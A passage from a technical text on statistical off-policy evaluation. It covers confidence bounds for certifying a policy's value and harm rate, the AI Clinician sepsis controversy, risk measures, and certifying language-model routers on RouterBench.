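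| Algorithm | No drift | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes no change | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

Slow drift did the most harm. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast changes made the estimates more variable, which widened the intervals, so the first algorithm kept the existing policy more often.

SPIN computes a weighted return for each past episode, fits a smooth curve to these returns over time and extends it into the future. It estimates the error with the wild bootstrap, which repeatedly flips the signs of the deviations from the curve at random and refits the curve. The resulting interval is only approximate in finite samples. It also requires the policy's value to follow the chosen type of curve, so a sudden change, such as a robot damaging a sensor, can make it fail. Some assumption about how the environment changes is necessary,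 because past data couldn't be used to predict the future if the environment could change in any way.

### Cases that depend on one another

Suppose a log of 10,000 rows comes from 1,000 visitors who each came ten times, with the same action and outcome every time. The formula treats the rows as independent and subtracts 0.070 from the estimate, but the log contains only as much information as 1,000 independent rows, for which the margin should be 0.274. The bound would be false in about 15% of such logs.

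The analyst can detect this kind of dependence from visitor identifiers and remove it by treating each visitor as one observation. This means averaging each visitor's weighted returns and applying the inequality to the 1,000 averages. Dependence is harder to detect when the log does not record what connects the observations, for example when several patients caught an infection from the same source. If the logging policy learns from past rewards, the analyst needs the confidence sequences described earlier.

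### Policies that change later cases

One-step methods, including the confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues, assume that an action affects only its own case. Shared resources break this condition.

Suppose 100 people arrive each day, B uses one of 50 daily appointments, and B always fails once the appointments run out. The logging policy uses about ten appointments a day, so the log practically never contains a day when they ran out. The target policy would try to use about 90. Its value would be about 0.40 instead of 0.68, so the bound of 0.610 from 10,000 cases would be false, and this could not be detected from the log.

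Treating each day as one episode would make the weights correct, but each weight would be a product of 100 ratios, so the bound would be too loose to be useful. A more practical solution is to try the target policy on some randomly chosen days and compare whole days.

### Corrupted logs

Ozisik and Thomas studied in 2020 how tampering with logged data can defeat safety tests of this kind. In the running example with 1,000 cases, changing about 35 other entries into successes on B would push the bound above the true value. If the analyst can assume that at most $k$ entries are false, the lowest bound obtainable by changing up to $k$ entries is valid, because the true log is among those considered.

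### The AI Clinician

Several of these problems occur together in research on sepsis treatment. Doctors give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used hospital records to learn a policy for choosing doses.

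The training data came from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one hospital. Komorowski and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours, and used 48 variables to sort patients' conditions into a limited number of states. The policy chose among 25 dose combinations. Rewards were on a scale from −100 to 100, positive if the patient survived for 90 days and negative if the patient died.

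"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" built 500 versions of its policy from 80% of the data and used the other 20% to select the version with the highest 95% lower bound on its value. It then tested that version on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, where the outcome was survival in hospital. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI policy recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

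The lower bound came from bootstrapping a self-normalized estimate, not from an empirical Bernstein inequality. A caption in the paper calls the AI policy's higher value "guaranteed" within the accepted risk, but the bootstrap offers no such guarantee, and the paper did not correct for selecting the policy from 500 versions. The second set of hospitals avoids the selection problem because its data were not used to choose the policy.

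Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) quote their original justification for bootstrapping in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*: it needs less data than exact bounds and is "safe enough in high risk applications such as healthcare". Thomas's tests give this some support as far as the inequality is concerned. He tested 95% bootstrap bounds on a distribution with a heavy upper tail, with a million trials at each sample size. The bootstrap bounds were false slightly more than 5% of the time, while the exact bounds never failed.

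Exact bounds would probably have been uninformative because the patients' stays were too long. The average stay in the training hospital had about 14 steps. Suppose a policy recommends the same combination of doses at every step, and doctors choose it half the time at each step. Only about five of the 79,073 patients would then have received the recommended treatment throughout, each with a weight of 16,384. Even with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the range term would be 1.8, and no truncation threshold would bring the bound above zero. An approximate interval could still be computed, but it would depend on very few patients.

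The doctors' propensities are also unknown, so an analyst has to estimate them from how often doctors gave each dose to patients in similar recorded states. Anything the doctors noticed that isn't in the recorded state is a possible confounder. Neither the bootstrap nor an exact bound accounts for this.

### Objections and replies

Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, examined the treatments the system would suggest for individual patients. According to the reply to their paper, one of their main objections was that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored higher than the doctors did. This result makes the evaluation hard to trust.

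Komorowski and colleagues reply that the estimate for this policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest patients. They argue that this selection does not favor the AI policy in the same way, because the AI policy recommends more vasopressors than the doctors gave.

Self-normalization makes the problem of missing overlap worse. Suppose half of the patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill, and doctors treat all the severe cases and none of the mild ones. Without treatment, 95% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones would survive, so never treating anyone has a value of 0.575. Plain weighting gives 0.475, which is too low and therefore safe for a lower bound. Self-normalized weighting divides this by the average weight of 0.5 and gives 0.95, which is well above the true value.

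The second part rules out a simple preference for withholding treatment, but not other errors. If doctors gave higher doses to patients they thought they could still save, and did not record why, higher doses would look better in the data than they are.

The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time, so the policy usually avoids very rare treatments. But in the other 237 states, each recommended action a doctor took would multiply the patient's weight by at least 20.

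To show that their model of patients was accurate, Komorowski and colleagues simulated the doctors' policy in it. The predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This tests the model on the treatments that doctors usually gave, but the AI policy's value depends on what happens when patients are treated differently.

Jeter and colleagues' own attempt to reproduce the results is weaker evidence. They used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. A fair objection in the reply is that this sample leaves out the decision whether to start treatment at all.

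The original paper also reports that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI policy's recommendations. This pattern could arise even if the recommendations had no effect, because the sickest patients may be the ones who need unusual doses. The paper also acknowledges that the AI policy used some laboratory results before doctors would have had them. A bound for such a policy would not apply to one that must wait for the results.

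Komorowski and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept that was far from ready for clinical use and needed prospective trials. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal also contributed to *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which discusses how to assess such systems.

Later work on sepsis restricts the policy to treatments that appear in the data. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), the policy cannot recommend vasopressors in a state where no patient received them. This avoids the worst gaps in overlap. It also makes the policy agree with doctors more often, as the paper notes, so this agreement is not independent evidence that the policy is sensible.

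A bound on a policy's value assumes that doctors follow the policy exactly, but they may not. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) combines a retrospective evaluation of a treatment model with a survey. If doctors in the running example followed the target policy in a random half of cases and their old habits in the rest, the value would be 0.60. The expected bound for the target policy with 10,000 cases is 0.610, so even a correct bound would overstate the value the hospital could expect.

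## Average value and rare serious harm

Even when every assumption holds, a lower bound on a policy's value applies only to the average outcome. Suppose a hospital scores outcomes from 0 for death to 1 for full recovery. Under one policy, every patient scores 0.68. Under another, 999 patients in 1,000 score about 0.6807 and one dies. Both policies have a value of 0.68. If the hospital tried each on 1,000 patients and saw exactly these results, the empirical Bernstein bounds would be 0.671 for the first policy and 0.670 for the second. In more than a third of 1,000-patient trials of the second policy, nobody would die, and its bound would then be higher than the first policy's.

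A lower bound on the average also limits the death rate. Since no score exceeds 1, a value of at least 0.670 means that at most 33% of patients die. Ruling out a death rate above 1 in 1,000 this way would require a bound of 0.999, which neither policy could reach.

The hospital could instead give deaths a much lower score, such as −1,000. The average would then reflect them, but the range would grow to 1,001. With 1,000 live trials, the range term alone would be 8.6, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 86,000 trials. Bounding the rate of deaths separately avoids both the larger range and the need to choose a score for a death.

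### Bounding the harm rate

Let $Z$ be 1 if a case ends in serious harm and 0 otherwise. A policy's harm rate is the expectation of $Z$ when that policy chooses the actions. To certify that the harm rate is below a preset limit, an analyst needs an upper bound on the rate that is below that limit.

Suppose a live trial of $n$ cases produces no harm. The average and the sample variance are both zero, so the empirical Bernstein upper bound consists of the range term alone:

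$$\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

If no harm occurs, the empirical Bernstein upper bound on the harm rate falls below 1 in 1,000 after about 8,600 trials at 95% confidence. The exact binomial bound requires only about 3,000 trials, while Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 million. A policy with harm rate $q$ causes no harm in $n$ trials with probability $(1-q)^n$, and the exact bound rules out every $q$ for which this probability is below $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the resulting limit is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. If one harm occurs, the exact bound requires about 4,700 trials and the empirical Bernstein bound about 12,300.

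With logged data, the analyst averages the weighted flags $wZ$. In the running example these can be as large as 9, so a log with no harm must contain about 77,000 cases for the empirical Bernstein bound to fall below 1 in 1,000.

Much of that increase is unavoidable. Suppose B harms one case in 900 and A harms none. The target policy's harm rate is then exactly 1 in 1,000, but harm occurs in only one logged case in 9,000. About 5% of logs with 27,000 cases would contain no harm, so no valid 95% method could certify the policy from many fewer cases. A betting bound with the largest possible stake can certify it from about 27,000 cases, but a single harm after B would reduce the skeptic's wealth to zero.

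An upper bound on harm can also be false if large weights are truncated or if an action is missing from the log, because both lower the estimated harm rate. They also lower the estimate when rewards are non-negative, but this does not invalidate a lower bound on the reward.

In the earlier trial example, one patient in a thousand was at high risk, and the trial treated such patients with probability 1/1000. If the treatment always killed them, a policy of treating everyone would have a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, but the log would contain only one such death per million patients. Certifying a lower rate from a harm-free log would take at least three million patients, or 8.6 million with the empirical Bernstein bound. Truncating the weights at 5 would reduce the expected estimate of the harm rate to 5 in a million.

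### Bounds on the whole distribution

A harm flag requires a threshold between harmful and acceptable outcomes. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, bound the whole distribution of returns instead. They estimate the share of returns at or below a level $t$ by

$$\hat F(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbf 1\{R_i\le t\},$$

where the indicator is 1 if the return $R_i$ is at most $t$ and 0 otherwise. At any one level this is an ordinary average of weighted 0-or-1 rewards, so the earlier inequalities apply. The analyst computes an interval at each of several levels and divides $\delta$ among them. The true share can never fall as $t$ rises, so these intervals also limit it between the chosen levels. The resulting band gives simultaneous bounds on the mean, the variance, the quantiles and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a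 chosen fraction of the worst outcomes.

In the hospital example, the worst 1% of outcomes average 0.68 under the first policy and 0.613 under the second. The worst 0.1% average 0.68 under the first and 0 under the second. The first percentile does not show the deaths, because they make up less than 1% of cases. It is 0.6807 under the second policy, slightly higher than under the first.

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) shows how to bound the error in a risk measure using the error in the estimated distribution of returns. If the estimated share of returns at or below each level is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, many risk measures are wrong by at most $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ depends on the measure. For returns between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1 for the mean, 3 for the variance and $1/\alpha$ for the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the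 error is therefore at most 0.01 for the mean, but the bound for the average of the worst 1% is 1, which is uninformative because it spans the full range of returns.

This conversion is pessimistic for rare outcomes because it assumes the same error at every level. With 10,000 live trials, the standard error is 0.005 for an outcome that occurs half the time and 0.0003 for one that occurs once in 1,000 cases. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives empirical Bernstein limits that use the sample variance at each chosen level.

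Huang and colleagues also compare two ways of estimating the share of returns at or below $t$. An analyst can weight those returns directly, or weight the returns above $t$ and subtract the result from 1. The answers differ because the average weight in a log is rarely exactly 1. Each estimate has low variance when the returns it weights are rare, so they propose using whichever has the lower sample variance at each $t$. In a simulated gridworld with a costly cliff, weighting the high costs estimated the average of the worst outcomes much more accurately than weighting the low ones. A doubly robust estimate, which adds a model, reduced the errors further for episodes of up to 200 steps.

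### Learning to avoid bad outcomes

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) uses such bounds to learn a policy. Its motivating example is a clinician who accepts a slightly less effective treatment because its results vary less and severe adverse events are rarer. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest lower bound on a chosen risk measure. The learned policy then falls short of the best one by at most twice the best policy's margin, by the same argument that Jin and colleagues used for average rewards.

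Wan and colleagues' method also handles policies that sometimes choose actions the logging policy never takes in the same context. Jin and colleagues' approach gives such policies an infinite margin. Wan and colleagues instead assume the worst outcome in those contexts and add the fraction of the log with those contexts to the error allowed in the distribution. This works because a distribution function's values lie between 0 and 1, so missing information about 2% of cases can change any value by at most 0.02.

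The paper concludes that learning with these risk measures is statistically no harder than learning for the average, in the sense that, as the log grows, the error shrinks at the same rate for both. But the constant $L$ multiplies the error, and it is 100 times as large for the worst 1% as for the mean, so the same guarantee takes 10,000 times as many cases. Even for the single policy "always B" in the running example, under the paper's inequality, it takes about seven million cases to bring the error in the distribution down to 0.01.

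### Weighting harmful or harmless outcomes

Bourigault and Bourigault study how the choice between the two estimates affects certification. In their main application, an operator decides which language model answers each request and needs evidence that, say, 99% of requests stay within a cost budget. A request over budget counts as harmful. The permitted harm rate is $u$, here 1%, and $p=1-u$.

Suppose both actions in the running example cause harm in 1% of cases. The weighted flag for harmful cases has a variance of 0.081, and the one for harmless cases has a variance of 7.05. To use the empirical Bernstein inequality to show that the harm rate is below 2%, an analyst needs about 18,000 cases when weighting the harmful ones and about 535,000 when weighting the harmless ones.

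The difference arises because the number of B's in the log varies by chance. Almost every B is harmless and adds 9 to the harmless total, so a few extra B's noticeably raise the estimated share of harmless cases. They barely affect the weighted total for harmful cases, which depends mainly on the few harms in the log. In a live trial every weight is 1, so both calculations have the same variance.

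A better inequality cannot remove the disadvantage if the analyst has only the indicators of harmless outcomes. Suppose a log covers two actions chosen with equal probability, and there are two candidate policies, one that always picks the first action and one that always picks the second. A harmless outcome on the first action adds 2 to the first policy's total, and a harmless outcome on the second action adds 2 to the second policy's total. A harmful outcome on either action adds nothing to either total, so the analyst can count the harms but cannot tell which action preceded them.

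### Matched sample requirements

The paper measures this loss in a problem with $K$ candidates. Each candidate always picks its own action, which the logging policy takes with probability $1/W$. Either every candidate has a harm rate of $u+\gamma$, just above the limit, or exactly one has the lower rate $u-\gamma$. The analyst must usually find and certify the safe candidate, but may certify an unsafe one with probability at most $\delta$. Up to constant factors, the number of cases required is

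$$\frac{Wu\ln(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2}\quad\text{with the full log},\qquad \frac{Wp\ln(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2}\quad\text{with harmless indicators only}.$$

A rough calculation explains both. The log contains about $nu/W$ harms on a given action, and this count varies by about $\sqrt{nu/W}$. Lowering the harm rate by $\gamma$ reduces the count by $n\gamma/W$, which exceeds that variation once $n$ is greater than about $Wu/\gamma^2$. The number of harmless outcomes on the action is about $np/W$ and varies by about $\sqrt{np/W}$, so the same change exceeds the variation only once $n$ is greater than about $Wp/\gamma^2$. At a 1% limit, the $n$ needed when counting harmless outcomes is 99 times the $n$ needed when counting harms.

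Bourigault and Bourigault prove that empirical Bernstein bounds on the appropriate indicators achieve both rates, and that no method can improve on these rates by more than constant factors. If $\gamma$ is a fixed fraction of $u$, halving the permitted harm rate doubles the requirement for full logs and roughly quadruples the other requirement.

The theorem's constants are loose. With two equally likely actions, a 1% limit, $\gamma=0.5\%$, 95% confidence and a 90% chance of success, the theorem places the number of cases needed with full logs between about 120 and 112,000. In simulation, the empirical Bernstein bound on harmful outcomes needed 15,600. By the theorem, any method restricted to harmless indicators needs at least 23,500, so the restriction is a disadvantage in this case even with loose constants. The empirical Bernstein bound on harmless outcomes needed 740,000, and an exact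 test on the same indicators needed 421,000. When the exact test also used the number of times each action was logged, it needed only 6,800.

### Two totals that recover the better bound

An operator who deletes individual records to save space may keep only the sums for harmless cases. The weights generally vary with the context, so action counts are not enough to recover the sums for harmful cases. The paper shows that it is enough to also keep each candidate's sum of weights and sum of squared weights over all cases. Subtracting the harmless sums from these totals gives the harmful sums.

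Suppose the log in the running example has 900 A's and 100 B's, and harm occurs in nine of the A's and one of the B's.

| | All cases | Harmless cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Sum of squared weights | 8,111.1 | 8,030 | 81.1 |

Dividing 10 by 1,000 gives an estimated harm rate of 1%. The sample variance is $(81.1-10^2/1000)/999$, or 0.081. The analyst would have obtained the same two numbers directly from the harmful cases, so Maurer and Pontil's inequality gives the same upper bound. With $K$ candidates and $m$ thresholds fixed in advance, replacing $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2Km/\delta)$ makes the bounds hold for every combination of candidate and threshold at once.

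### Assigning requests to language models

Bourigault and Bourigault tested the bounds on RouterBench, a dataset with the cost and quality of five language models' answers to 36,481 prompts. A router is a policy that assigns each prompt to a model. They built 32 routers from one part of the data, drew simulated logs from the rest and set a cost budget. The table shows how many logged requests are needed for a 90% chance of certifying a router with empirical Bernstein bounds at 95% confidence.

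| Requests allowed over budget | Logging policy | Weighting harmful outcomes | Weighting harmless outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All models equally likely | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 5% | All models equally likely | 1,900 | 26,700 |
| 5% | Mostly the cheapest fallback model | 8,600 | 13,700 |
| 1% | All models equally likely | 8,600 | More than 300,000 |

The gap is small in the third row because that logging policy resembles the routers the operator wants to certify. In the second row, a betting bound that also uses the weights needs about 1,500 requests, so weighting harmful outcomes has its largest advantage over methods that discard information about the weights.

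The choice also changed which router the operator would deploy. With 3,640 logged requests and a 5% limit, weighting harmful outcomes always certified a router, with an average quality of 0.607. Weighting harmless outcomes almost never certified one, which left the operator with a fallback model of quality 0.305. The best router within the limit had a quality of 0.614.

In a second study, seven configurations of open language models answered mathematics problems under a limit on answer length. When up to 10% of answers could exceed the limit and each configuration was equally likely to appear in the log, the two bounds needed 8,500 and 46,200 requests.

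### Selecting among routers

The candidates in these tests share one log, so the bounds must account for the search among them. In one simulation where all 32 candidates were slightly unsafe, a rule that corrected for neither the number of candidates nor the tuning of the bound certified one of them about 10% of the time, against a nominal error rate of 5%. That simulation can't separate the effects of the two missing corrections, but a stress test on RouterBench isolates the effect of the search. When a betting bound omitted only the correction for the number of routers, it gave false certificates in 26% of logs with 32 routers near the limit, 67% with 128 and 100% with 1,024. The corrected methods stayed below 1%.

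In the first simulation, splitting the log into one half for selecting a policy and one half for certifying it required 1.4 to 1.9 times as much data as a PAC-Bayes bound on the full log. On RouterBench, splitting required 6.6 to 11 times as much. The router selected on the first half was often a high-quality one just under the cost limit, and the second half was too small to certify it.

The guarantees assume known propensities, bounded weights, one decision per request, and candidates and thresholds fixed in advance. The matched requirements apply to specially constructed sets of candidates. For instance, adding duplicate routers increases the correction without making the search harder. The RouterBench certificates apply to the finite collection of prompts from which the logs were drawn. Bourigault and Bourigault also note that their experiments do not show how often real systems keep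 only the harmless sums.

### Logging to reveal harm

A log designed for measuring average reward may contain few harms. When harm flags take the place of rewards, the earlier formula for the best logging policy makes each action's probability proportional to

$$\pi(a)\sqrt{g(a)},$$

where $g(a)$ is the probability of harm after action $a$. Suppose A harms 4% of cases and B harms 0.01%, and the target policy picks A with probability 0.1. The best logging policy picks A 69% of the time, which reduces the second moment almost fivefold compared with logging under the target policy. It also causes harm in 2.8% of logged cases instead of 0.4%, so it suits simulations and computing costs better than patients.

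On RouterBench, logging of this kind reduced the data a betting bound needed by a factor of 2.3 to 6 when the harm rate was 10% or 20% below the limit. When the harm rate was 50% below, logging this way helped little or not at all, because the range term mattered more. The design also requires a rough estimate of each action's harm rate beforehand.

### Choosing δ and the limit

The limit on the harm rate is the highest rate considered acceptable, while $\delta$ is the highest allowed probability that a policy exceeding that limit passes the test. In a 95% certificate that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the remaining 5% is the allowed probability of passing a policy whose harm rate is too high, not anyone's chance of being harmed.

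Comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes gives a starting point for $\delta$. Suppose deploying a policy that exceeds the limit would do 1,000 times as much harm as keeping the current policy for another month. The expected harm from testing such a policy is then equivalent to at most 50 months' delay at $\delta=0.05$ and at most one month's delay at $\delta=0.001$.

Lowering $\delta$ takes fairly little extra data because the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. If no harm occurs in a live trial, showing that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 with the exact bound takes about 3,000 cases at $\delta=0.05$, 6,900 at 0.001 and 13,800 at one in a million. But if there is a 1% chance that the propensities are wrong enough to make the bound false, lowering $\delta$ from 0.001 to one in a million barely changes the overall risk of a false bound.

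The limit on the rate of harm should depend on how often the policy will act. A policy that makes a million decisions a year would cause about 1,000 harms at a rate of 1 in 1,000. To keep the expected number below ten, the limit must be 1 in 100,000, and certifying that takes about 300,000 harm-free trials.

The required average value should be high enough to justify switching policies. If the new policy in the running example has to be better by 0.05, the required value rises from 0.52 to 0.57 and certification takes about 4,500 cases instead of 2,400. If the required value stays at 0.52 but $\delta$ is lowered to 0.001, certification would take about 4,900 cases.

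If an analyst relaxes the requirement after seeing the bound, the bound's guarantee still holds because it does not depend on the requirement, but the company may deploy a policy that it would have rejected beforehand. Changing the definition of harm after seeing the outcomes is worse, because it can invalidate the bound unless $\delta$ was divided among all the possible definitions.

### Many deployments

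A company that updates its policy 20 times a year runs 20 tests, and the risk of a false certificate builds up across them as it does across candidates. Using $\delta=0.0025$ for each test keeps the chance of any false certificate during the year at or below 5%. If no harm occurs in the trials and the limit is 1 in 1,000, each test then needs about 6,000 cases instead of about 3,000. If the number of tests has no fixed end, the company can give each one a shrinking share of the 5%, as with repeated looks at one log.

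A false certificate affects every decision the policy makes until someone notices, so the damage depends on how long the policy runs and how closely the company monitors it. When the assumptions hold, grossly unsafe policies rarely pass. A policy that harms one case in 1,000 has a 5% chance of causing no harm in 3,000 trials. That chance falls to 0.25% for a policy that harms one case in 500, and to less than one in a trillion for one that harms one in 100.

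### Inconclusive results

A policy that fails certification may still be safe. A trial of 2,000 cases cannot certify a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, even if no harm occurs. With 3,000 cases, a single harm prevents certification, so a policy that harms one case in 2,000 would fail in about 78% of trials. A policy with a tenth of the permitted harm rate would still fail in about 26%.

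Showing that a policy is dangerous requires a lower bound on its harm rate above the limit. In a trial of 3,000 cases, that takes at least seven harms at 95% confidence. With one to six harms, the trial cannot establish whether the policy is dangerous or safe.

Whether a policy is certified can also depend on which bound is used. In the study of answer lengths, a betting bound computed from 9,800 logged requests certified a router, with an upper bound of 9.7% on how often it would exceed the length limit and a permitted rate of 10%. A PAC-Bayes bound computed from the same log did not certify any router. On 2,000 new problems, the certified router exceeded the length limit 5.1% of the time.

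The current policy may cause more harm than the candidate, so keeping it after an inconclusive result is not automatically safer. A company can bound the current policy's harm rate from the same log without weights, splitting $\delta$ between the two policies' bounds. It can also collect more data, using a confidence sequence if the decision to continue depends on the results so far.
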